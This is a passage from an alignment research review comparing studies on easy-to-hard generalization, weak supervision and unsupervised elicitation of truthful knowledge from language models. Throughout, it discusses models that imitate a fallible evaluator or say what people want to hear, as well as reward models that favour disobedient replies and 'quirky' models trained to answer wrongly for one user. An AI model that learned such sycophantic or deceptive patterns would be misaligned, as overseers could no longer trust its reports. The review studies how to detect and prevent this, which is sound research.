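Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on either easy or hard questions and tested both versions on hard ones. They used four datasets: ARC (science questions from US school grades 3 to 8), part of MMLU (high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8k (mathematics word problems for schoolchildren).

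Six of the seven measures of hardness reflect what makes a question hard for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how little probability several smaller models, of roughly 7 billion parameters, gave the right answer. The measures correlate only weakly with one another, but on nearly all of them the models were less accurate on harder questions.

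The main result is the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provides:

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U).

Here E and H are a model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data and on hard data, and U is its accuracy without training. If the model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, the SGR is 80%. The formula resembles the one for PGR, but its lower baseline is the strong model's accuracy before training instead of a weak supervisor's accuracy.

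The table gives results for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. "Training" here means putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Rated 1 out of 3 by experts | Rated 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Recall and understanding | Analysis and evaluation | 100% ± 20 |
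| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Training on easy data achieved at least 70% of the gain from training on hard data in every row, but only the ARC results by grade and by type of thinking are at all precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero. SGR divides the gain from easy data by the gain from hard data, so it becomes unstable when the gain from hard data is small. On ARC as a whole, ten examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%. With a gap of about six points, a one-point error in the score after easy training changes the SGR by about 17 percentage points.

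Hase and colleagues got similar results when they finetuned a small number of added weights on 160 examples, except on GSM8k, where easy data did worse. Model size made little difference. On the MMLU questions, SGR was near 100% for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. When the researchers tested the model on college questions, grade 8 examples gave 74% of the benefit of college examples. Grade 3 examples gave 57%, which is surprisingly high for questions meant for eight-year-olds.

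Examples in a prompt might only show a model how to lay out its answers. This could explain much of the gain on GSM8k, where accuracy rose from 4.8% without examples to 56.2% with eight. To test this, the researchers wrote trivially simple questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format cannot be the whole explanation. They did not run this test on GSM8k.

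Their preferred explanation is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. A few correct answers may be enough to make it answer from an internal representation of what is true, which would apply equally to easy and hard questions. Such a model would behave like the direct translator.

The researchers also tested training on easy and hard data that both contained wrong labels, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On hard MMLU questions, a linear probe trained on easy data did better than one trained on hard data once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data. This favours labelling only the questions people can judge, at least when labelling the others would produce many wrong labels.

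### Evaluators and answer generators

Most of those questions ask a model to choose among a few answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied competition mathematics, where a model has to write out a solution. The MATH dataset sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The researchers gave their models solutions only for levels 1 to 3 and used levels 4 and 5 as the hard problems.

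The researchers distinguished between generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score them. The evaluators were reward models, like those used in RLHF, trained to predict whether each step of a solution is right, whether the final answer is right, or both. The researchers then used these evaluators on hard problems in two ways.

In one method, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and the evaluator's scores determined the final answer. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator answered 52.5% of the 500 test problems correctly. Without an evaluator, taking the most common answer among 256 solutions was correct on 43% to 46% of the problems, depending on the training data. The evaluator helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, although it was trained on correct labels only for easy ones.

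Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. Their result clearly shows that an evaluator can remain useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that evaluators generalize better than generators, because an evaluator has more room to help when the generator fails more often. A direct test would measure how much worse each kind of model performs on hard problems when it trains on easy problems instead of hard ones.

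The evaluator's other use was in reinforcement learning, where its scores were part of the reward. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models that started from one of the two sets of training solutions.

| Training | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on solutions at all levels | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Finetuning on hard solutions only | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Finetuning on easy solutions only | 14.9% | 28.8% |
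| The same, then reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The overall score of 34.0% was better than the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which had trained on all levels. But nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more problems solved out of the 262 implied by the percentages. With the other set of training solutions, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39. The voting results are therefore better evidence of transfer to hard problems than the overall score for reinforcement learning.

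Finetuning only on solutions to easy problems worked about as well on hard problems as finetuning on solutions to hard ones, which agrees with the results on school and college questions. Training on easy problems also helped somewhat with harder ones in programming. When an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems rose from 1% to 3%.

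### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues ran easy-to-hard experiments alongside their work on weak supervisors. They reasoned that labelling easy examples correctly and hard ones badly is a natural kind of systematic error for a supervisor to make. Training only on correctly labelled easy examples isolates one part of that problem.

Their clearest negative result comes from chess puzzles. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a match between the person and the puzzle and updates both ratings, so a puzzle's rating reflects how difficult people find it. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, using up to 50,000 puzzles each time.

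The models became more accurate on the test puzzles overall. They often improved on puzzles rated as high as 1500, which were much harder than any in their training data. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as the same models without finetuning, or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard the models' task was, because they apply to a puzzle's whole sequence of moves and the models had to predict only the first.

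The language tasks had no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues trained models of different sizes on correct labels and defined an example's difficulty as the smallest size at and above which every model answered it correctly. They then trained models on equally large sets of examples with different maximum difficulties and tested them on examples of every difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as the training sets included harder examples. But large models trained on easy examples often still did well, and small models got worse when the training examples became too hard for them to fit.

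Every training label was correct, so the lower accuracy after training on easy examples did not come from copied errors. A model can therefore fall short of its ceiling because its training examples do not cover the full range of the task. In weak-to-strong experiments, a student whose supervisor is reliable only on easy examples might do poorly on hard ones both because it copies wrong labels there and because it learns too little from the easy ones.

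In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned many of these comparisons into difficulty ratings. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized well, but errors in the ratings may partly explain this result. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for small models. If the ratings were noisy, the "easy" training set would have included some hard questions.

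### Difficulty as models experience it

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, replaced human ideas of difficulty entirely. They collected the published test results of thousands of language models and applied item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In the version they used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

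P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers found the abilities (θ) and difficulties (β) that best fit the results, then sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They finetuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

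These difficulty scores were largely unrelated to human ones. One grade 3 question asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest group, and two models of about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. One postgraduate question about a technique for depositing thin films fell in the easiest group. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with model difficulty on GSM8k (0.49) but not on MATH (−0.08).

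Training on one level of difficulty did not consistently improve results on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups but did much worse on the harder half. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Gains were generally largest when the training and test questions were close in difficulty, and when the gap was wide enough, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one.

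Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer between difficulty levels. They give three reasons why their results differ: earlier measures mixed questions that models find easy with ones they find hard, the studies compared only two or three levels, and some covered a narrow range of skills.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. With the invented scores below, the same experiment can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

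| | Untrained | After easy training | After hard training | Gain over untrained | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with much to gain | 50% | 58% | 60% | +8 points | 80% |
| A model with little to gain | 60% | 61% | 61% | +1 point | 100% |
| A model that easy training slightly harms | 40% | 39% | 50% | −1 point | −10% |

Hase and colleagues would report the second model as a complete success, while Kordi and colleagues would report almost no generalization. Something like this seems to have happened with ARC, which both groups used. Kordi and colleagues found gains close to zero for nearly every combination of training and test groups, including neighbouring ones. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, meaning finetuned on many kinds of questions, and probably had little left to learn from 117 more questions. If no training data helps, the result can't show whether easy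 data can replace hard data.

Kordi and colleagues also left out the scores of models tested on the same group they trained on. Without these, nobody can calculate an SGR for their hardest questions. Scores from neighbouring groups are a rough substitute, and on MMLU-Pro they show that some training did help. The loss of accuracy on distant groups is therefore evidence that easy data was a poor replacement for hard data there.

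The size of the gap in difficulty between training and test examples is the least controversial part of the explanation. SGR fell from 74% to 57% as the training examples became easier, the chess models improved at ratings of 1500 but not 2000, and the MMLU-Pro gains shrank as the gap widened. The gap between "easy" and "hard" is different in each of these studies.

Results from the same data can also depend on how hardness is defined. Human measures of hardness may put questions of every difficulty for models into both the easy and hard sets. The easy training set then includes questions that models often get wrong, so good transfer to the hard set is unsurprising. Grouping questions by how often models fail removes this overlap, but it may also group together questions with misleading wording or unusual content, which have little in common with the rest of the dataset.

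The amount of training data matters too. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides a model's error after finetuning into two main parts. The first comes from having a limited number of examples, n. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is larger for hard data because the model has to change more to fit it. The second comes from the mismatch between the training and test questions, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

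Quadrupling the number of easy examples therefore halves the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so the best difficulty to train on rises with the amount of data. This fits the findings that easy data worked with ten or 160 examples but failed on hard chess puzzles with up to 50,000. It does not explain why Kordi and colleagues found weak transfer with groups of only about 76 to 1,200 questions.

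Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised finetuning, which may be part of the reason. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods on planning-type problems, training on small instances and testing on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised finetuning improved accuracy on the larger instances, and reinforcement learning did best.

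Even with reinforcement learning, the results depend on what the model can already do. With the usual method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. The model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 24.9% after training on all five levels. Training on a random selection of problems from all levels, matched in size to the easy set, gave an even lower score, so the shorter training did not cause the improvement.

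*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) appears to report the opposite. Only training on the hardest part of GSM8k, a set of school math problems, improved a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. But even the hardest GSM8k problems were probably easy enough for this model to solve, and the AIME test had only 15 questions. The model solved six after training on the hard problems, and five after training on easy ones or without this training.

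Together, the studies support a limited form of easy-to-hard generalization. Easy examples can be nearly as useful as hard ones when the model already has the relevant knowledge and the test examples are only moderately harder than the training examples. They become less useful as this gap in difficulty grows, and extended training on a narrow range of easy examples can hurt performance.

### What success on hard questions rules out

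A model's success on hard questions is strong evidence that it isn't imitating labellers who would fail them. Suppose the people who label its training data can answer school questions but would get only 40 of 100 college questions right, and the model trained on their school answers gets 57 right. If a model that answered from its own knowledge would be right 57% of the time, and one that imitated the labellers would be right 40% of the time, the result favours the first by about 350 to 1, treating the questions as independent.

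The model might instead imitate an expert who knows the answers to college questions. It could do this only as well as its own knowledge allowed, so we would also expect it to get about 57 right. The test cannot distinguish this model from one that reports the truth, because the expert's answers are correct on both the easy and hard questions.

The result therefore matters for the evaluator-fitting claim only if the model could predict the weaker labellers' answers and had some tendency to do so when trained on these labels. The experiments on school and college questions do little to encourage such imitation. The training examples are exam questions with correct answers, and nothing indicates that they come from someone who could not answer harder ones. Pretraining text probably contains many exam questions followed by correct answers, and far fewer followed by answers from someone who found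 the questions too hard.

More easy examples also could not reveal which alternative the model had learned. Correct answers to easy questions fit the truth, the expert and the weaker labeller equally well, so in the Bayesian account of training they don't change the relative probabilities of the three. The model's answers to hard questions therefore depend on which pattern it favoured before training. These experiments mostly show that models favour "the correct answer to an exam question" over "the answer of someone at the level of these examples".

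Most of the datasets share this limitation. Their answer keys are right on hard questions too, so a model doesn't have to choose between the right answer and a fallible judge's answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could use only questions that people had labelled reliably. Kordi and colleagues looked for wrong answers in their hardest groups and found only five on GSM8k, less than 4% of the group. Sun and colleagues trained their evaluators partly on the easier problems from a collection in which people had checked solutions at every level of difficulty. An evaluator that predicted what those people would say about a solution to a hard problem would usually have been right.

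Difficulty for people is also more relevant than difficulty for models to whether models copy their supervisors' mistakes. A model that imitated people would answer the rolling-ball question correctly, even though many models get it wrong. The most useful measure would be how often the actual labellers get each question wrong, which neither grade level nor models' failure rate provides.

Chess comes closest to testing whether models learn to find the best move or to play like a reasonably good player. In an easy puzzle, the best move is also the one a reasonably good player would find. In a very hard puzzle, the two often differ, and the models had seen many human games during pretraining. They may have failed to improve on puzzles rated 2000 or above because easy puzzles had taught them to play like a reasonably good player. But the hard puzzles may also have been too difficult for them,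 or they may have learned to look for the simple tactics that solve easy puzzles.

The models' wrong moves could help distinguish these explanations. A model that imitates people should make human mistakes more often than a model trained on hard puzzles does. Burns and colleagues, however, scored only whether each move was right.

Graduate-level science questions would also be suitable. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts correctly answer at most 72% of the questions in one such dataset, so a model that imitated an expert would get more than a quarter of them wrong. Kordi and colleagues tried an extended version of this dataset, but each group contained fewer than 55 questions and the models showed no meaningful learning.

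Questions that people cannot judge may also differ from easy ones in ways other than difficulty. In the planning experiments, models that had learned to solve small problems could often solve larger ones in the same form, but they hardly improved, or got worse, on problems that used the same procedures in a different form. A SmartVault plan that relies on unknown physics may be a different kind of problem from a simple break-in, as well as a harder one.

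*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related problem for developers who hope to train models on tasks they can check and then use them on research they cannot check. Tests on the checkable tasks don't show whether a model will behave the same way on the research, and developers have no way to judge the research itself. Good performance at writing offers little reassurance about how a model will do on such research, because people can judge writing fairly reliably.

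## Tests that set truth against another pattern fitting the same data

Easy-to-hard experiments rarely make a model choose between the truth and what a fallible person would say. Other experiments force this choice. Researchers train or steer a model on examples that two patterns fit equally well, then test it on examples where the patterns give different answers. One pattern is the truth, and the other might be a character's opinion or the political leaning of a statement. These tests are the closest laboratory version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

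Researchers can't tell from a low score alone which pattern a model learned. If the rival pattern is unrelated to the truth, a model that follows it will be right about half the time on a yes-or-no task, and so will a model that has learned nothing. To distinguish the two, researchers can also score the model against the answers that fit the rival pattern, or they can test it on examples where the rival pattern is always wrong. A model that follows the rival pattern will score far below 50% on those examples.

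### Christiano's proposed experiment

Christiano proposed an experiment along these lines in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), some months before the SmartVault report. He imagines a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers want it to answer English questions about the grammar, word meanings, or tone of French sentences (for instance, whether the speaker seems angry or sad).

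The developers pretend that they can check only grammar and definitions, using a textbook and a dictionary. They finetune the model on correct answers in those two categories, and bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict what comes next in a French text. If it answers badly, it probably didn't learn to report the information about tone that it already uses. Because some categories may be harder than others, Christiano suggests testing two models on the same category after training only one of them on it.

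He guessed that training on two categories would not be enough, but thought success would be much more likely if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer whether the author is angry or sad. Penalising such replies, and replies that contradict one another, would leave only models that tell the truth and models that make things up convincingly. Since the model must be accurate about grammar and definitions anyway, telling the truth about everything might be easiest to learn.

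Christiano thought pessimists should eventually become less worried if the answers about tone were accurate. His own main reason for pessimism would then be what he calls the instrumental policy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which he did not expect in models like GPT-3. If the answers were poor for more ordinary reasons, researchers could start studying the problem immediately. Convincing but false answers would seriously challenge the most optimistic views of alignment. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%.

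Christiano also identified a weakness in the experiment. Pretraining text contains honest answers to questions about French but few convincing made-up ones. The model might answer truthfully about tone only because honest answers are more familiar, and that familiarity would not help with questions that no human has answered. He suggested avoiding this by using a domain with no pretraining text, for example by having a StarCraft-playing model learn to explain its games.

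### Replies that a person on the internet would give

In ordinary instruction data, the better reply is usually also the one a cooperative person would write. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked which of these two patterns a reward model learns. They built 69 combinations of training and test data, some of which separate following an instruction from behaving like a typical human writer.

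Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids a reply in capitals but offers $100 for one, so a person might well answer in capitals. The models had at first seemed to generalize very well. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge replies to Python programming instructions was 84% accurate on US history questions.

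Clymer and colleagues found that the models typically preferred low-perplexity replies, meaning text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability. This partly explains both results, since a correct answer about history is often the more probable text. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than standard finetuning but were still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest combinations. The researchers chose those 15 for their difficulty, so the figure does not indicate how often reward models fail in general.

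### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They finetuned eight open models on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's rule labels a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high.

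The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity in Alice's prompts. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to output both fit this training data perfectly, but they differ in Bob's prompts. The hardest test used the easiest quarter of Alice's examples for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing, so the probe had to generalize to harder questions as well as to an untruthful model.

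The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.53 on average against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy examples to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

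The table gives the results of the best method on five of the datasets in the hardest test.

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero | 92% |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a negation such as "not" | 86% |
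| Is this sum correct? | Whether the first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The low figure for science questions is hard to interpret, because the finetuned models' behaviour there differed little between Alice and Bob.

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well as on the best layer. A developer could make this choice using only the trusted examples.

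Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not switch to following the model's output in Alice's prompts either. The probes therefore seem to follow the pattern in their training labels, even when it is a mistaken rule. Their success in Bob's prompts does not show that models have a general preference for truth.

The experiment also doesn't distinguish the truth from what Alice would say, because finetuning taught the models to answer correctly for Alice even on the hardest questions. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion would get the same score as one that tracked the truth. The results are good evidence that a probe can find correct answers inside a model whose outputs are wrong. They are much weaker evidence about an evaluator who is right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones, which is the case that matters for the human simulator.

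### Searching for truth without labels

If labels can mislead a model, developers might try to do without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements, such as "this review is positive" and "this review is negative". If the probe gives them probabilities p and r, the loss for the pair is

(p + r − 1)² + min(p, r)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory statements. The second is zero when one of the statements gets a probability of zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

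A probe that always recognises the true statement gets a loss of zero, but so does a probe that tracks the views of anyone with a definite opinion. If a character called Alice considers the review positive, a probe that tracks her opinion gives p = 1 and r = 0, whether or not she is right. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) inserted Alice's opinion into the prompts, and the probe learned to predict her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt only implied a character's opinion, and the methods still sometimes learned to predict it.

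Results on the quirky models were similar. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's. Adding unlabelled data from the cases of interest made CCS worse, perhaps because the data contained other patterns for the probe to find.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much better results with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds coherent, then finetunes the model on them. The search tries to maximise

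U = α · P − I.

P is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model gives to each example's label when shown all the other labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both marked true, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search typically starts from eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It keeps every change that raises U and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

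| Task | Finetuned on correct labels | Finetuned on people's labels | Finetuned on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |

ICM also reached about 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts was written by a man, about the same as training on correct labels. People reached 60%.

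TruthfulQA is the most relevant of these tasks because many of its wrong answers are common misconceptions. Labels that marked popular beliefs as true might also be coherent and easy for the model to predict. The search could have found those labels, but the resulting model was right 91% of the time. However, the test had been public for years, so the model may have seen its answers during pretraining, and Wen and colleagues could not check this for the Llama models they used.

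They also trained a reward model from ICM labels on 5,000 pairs of replies and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with high-quality human labels. The unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores are a reward model's ratings, so they are weaker evidence about truth than the TruthfulQA result.

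ICM labels contain some mistakes, but they worked better as prompt examples than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. In the arithmetic experiments with 19-digit numbers, by contrast, models' own errors did more harm than random ones. This may be because the arithmetic models had to learn a procedure from their labels, whereas the ICM labels only had to indicate a concept the model already had. A few consistent mistakes would obscure that concept less than random ones.

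To show the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than guessing. It was bound to fail, because the instructions asked only which poem was better and the model had no way to know about this invented preference.

Models quickly learned to follow prompt length when wrong labels depended on it, and the word "sun" is about as easy to detect. A pattern can therefore be simple without being salient. Labels can direct a model to such a pattern, but a method without labels finds only what the model already associates with the question.

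### Political leaning, toxicity and a professor's opinion

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that standard datasets make these methods look too reliable, because those datasets rarely contain a pattern more salient than the truth. They published a set of harder tests. Each method could use unlabelled examples of the task, correct labels for a much easier task (judging which of two numbers is larger), or both.

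The unsupervised methods included CCS and a related method that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which a model's internal activity differs most between contradictory answers. Another, bootstrapped prompting, shows the model its own earlier answers as examples over several rounds. The easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on the number comparisons. Most of the tests of salient patterns used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

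In the first test, the model was given a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and had to identify the correct one. The researchers added a distracting feature to the prompt, chosen at random regardless of which solution was correct.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
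| One solution has altered punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

Even the professor's opinion may not have determined every answer. A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. If a method scored 80% without the professor and 70% with him, it could have followed him on about a third of the problems and answered the rest as before (2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 50% = 70%).

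The next two tests used patterns that occur naturally in the text. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, and in the version used here a statement's accuracy is unrelated to its political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. This was still true of nearly every method when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes.

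Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

In the easy-to-hard results on LIAR, the probe learned only from correctly labeled number comparisons, which have no political leaning. Its direction still matched the leaning of political statements better than their accuracy. Correct labels on an easy task evidently did not ensure that the probe would track truth on a very different one.

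The model's limited knowledge may explain part of the failure on LIAR. An 8-billion-parameter model answering without written reasoning may often be unable to determine whether a politician's claim is true. The methods' answers would then agree with the facts less often, but this would not explain why they matched political leaning when the prompt was about something else. However, a model that can't determine the answer may be more likely to use another pattern.

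### Unbalanced examples and questions without answers

Developers who want to detect rare failures will mostly have examples of normal behaviour. To imitate this situation, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons was unaffected by the imbalance and reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

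Imbalanced training data was not always harmful. On mathematics solutions, CCS and PCA did about as well or better when every training example was wrong, but significantly worse when every example was right. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, attributes some of the poor results on computer commands to salient features such as length, which caused problems even with balanced data.

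The last challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give the mathematics confident scores and the opinions intermediate ones. The researchers measured this by relative confidence, the share of the variation in all scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. With equal numbers of each kind, it is

½ Var(M) / (½ Var(M) + ½ Var(O) + ¼ (difference in means)²),

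where M stands for the mathematics scores and O for the opinion scores. If the mathematics scores are all +2 or −2, the opinion scores are all +0.5 or −0.5, and each set averages zero, relative confidence is 94%. If the opinion scores are also +2 or −2, it falls to 50%.

Every method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. CCS had learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. When a question had no true answer, it followed another pattern instead of becoming uncertain. Something similar could happen with questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, and developers who couldn't answer them either would have no easy way to notice.

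### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. The first combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, so that unlabelled hard examples would reveal which concepts are salient in the task and labelled easy examples would exclude those unrelated to truth. The second combined many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the right concept.

One version does both. It gives each probe a weight that depends on how well it ranks the number comparisons, in proportion to

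e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But a probe for political leaning could get a large weight if it happened to do well on number comparisons.

The remedies helped in some cases. Combinations of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. No method did well on all three challenges. The researchers did not test supervised finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the results do not show how a student trained on a human evaluator's labels would behave on these datasets.

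### How much salience explains

Together, these experiments suggest that when two patterns fit the training data equally well, the model tends to learn the more salient one, whether that is the truth or the evaluator's opinion. This fits the Bayesian account of training, in which the model's starting preference decides such cases. The experiments also suggest that telling the model to report the truth may not be enough to change that preference.

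A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a general rule, so the evidence against one is strong. The results on LIAR show that models do not always favor truth over the other pattern, even when prompted for truth. The TruthfulQA result is evidence that models do not always favor common human beliefs either, though leakage makes it less reliable.

These experiments can't show how often a rival pattern would prevail over truth on the tasks developers care about. Canavan and colleagues chose sycophancy, political bias and toxicity because language models were already known to have problems with them. Farquhar and colleagues put a distracting opinion into the prompt. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a high failure rate partly reflects the choice of rivals. The datasets used to show that these methods work are biased the other way, because they rarely contain a strong rival.

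Salience also explains less than it may seem to, because the researchers mostly infer it from the results. They suggest that political leaning is more salient than factual accuracy because the methods followed political leaning. The ordering of the professor, punctuation and tense by salience has the same problem. Researchers could test the explanation better by first measuring each pattern's salience in the pretrained model, for instance by how readily an unsupervised method finds it, and then predicting which pattern a finetuned student will learn on new data.

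Few of the rival patterns resemble an evaluator's judgement. Political leaning and toxicity are properties of the text. The professor states his opinion openly, whereas a human simulator would have to infer the evaluator's opinion. The closest test is Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with an implied opinion, in which the methods learned to predict the character's opinion only some of the time.

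In several of these studies, the truth was easier to find in larger or more capable models. The probes on quirky models recovered more of the gap when the base model was more capable, and on TruthfulQA, ICM came closer to matching the results of training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. The objection from imitation saliency predicts that an evaluator's likely opinion also becomes easier to find in such models, but none of the studies measured this.

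## Evidence from training on human judgements

Most of the supervisors discussed so far were small models, probes or answer keys with added errors, used in place of people. Developers also train assistants directly on people's judgements, and researchers have studied the results since at least 2022. This evidence bears more directly on the evaluator-fitting claim but is harder to interpret, because the training does more than fit labels and many of the questions people ask have no answer key.

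### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Preference training, of which RLHF is the standard form, usually starts with an assistant that has already been through supervised finetuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example replies. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, that predicts which of two replies a rater will choose. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

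P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

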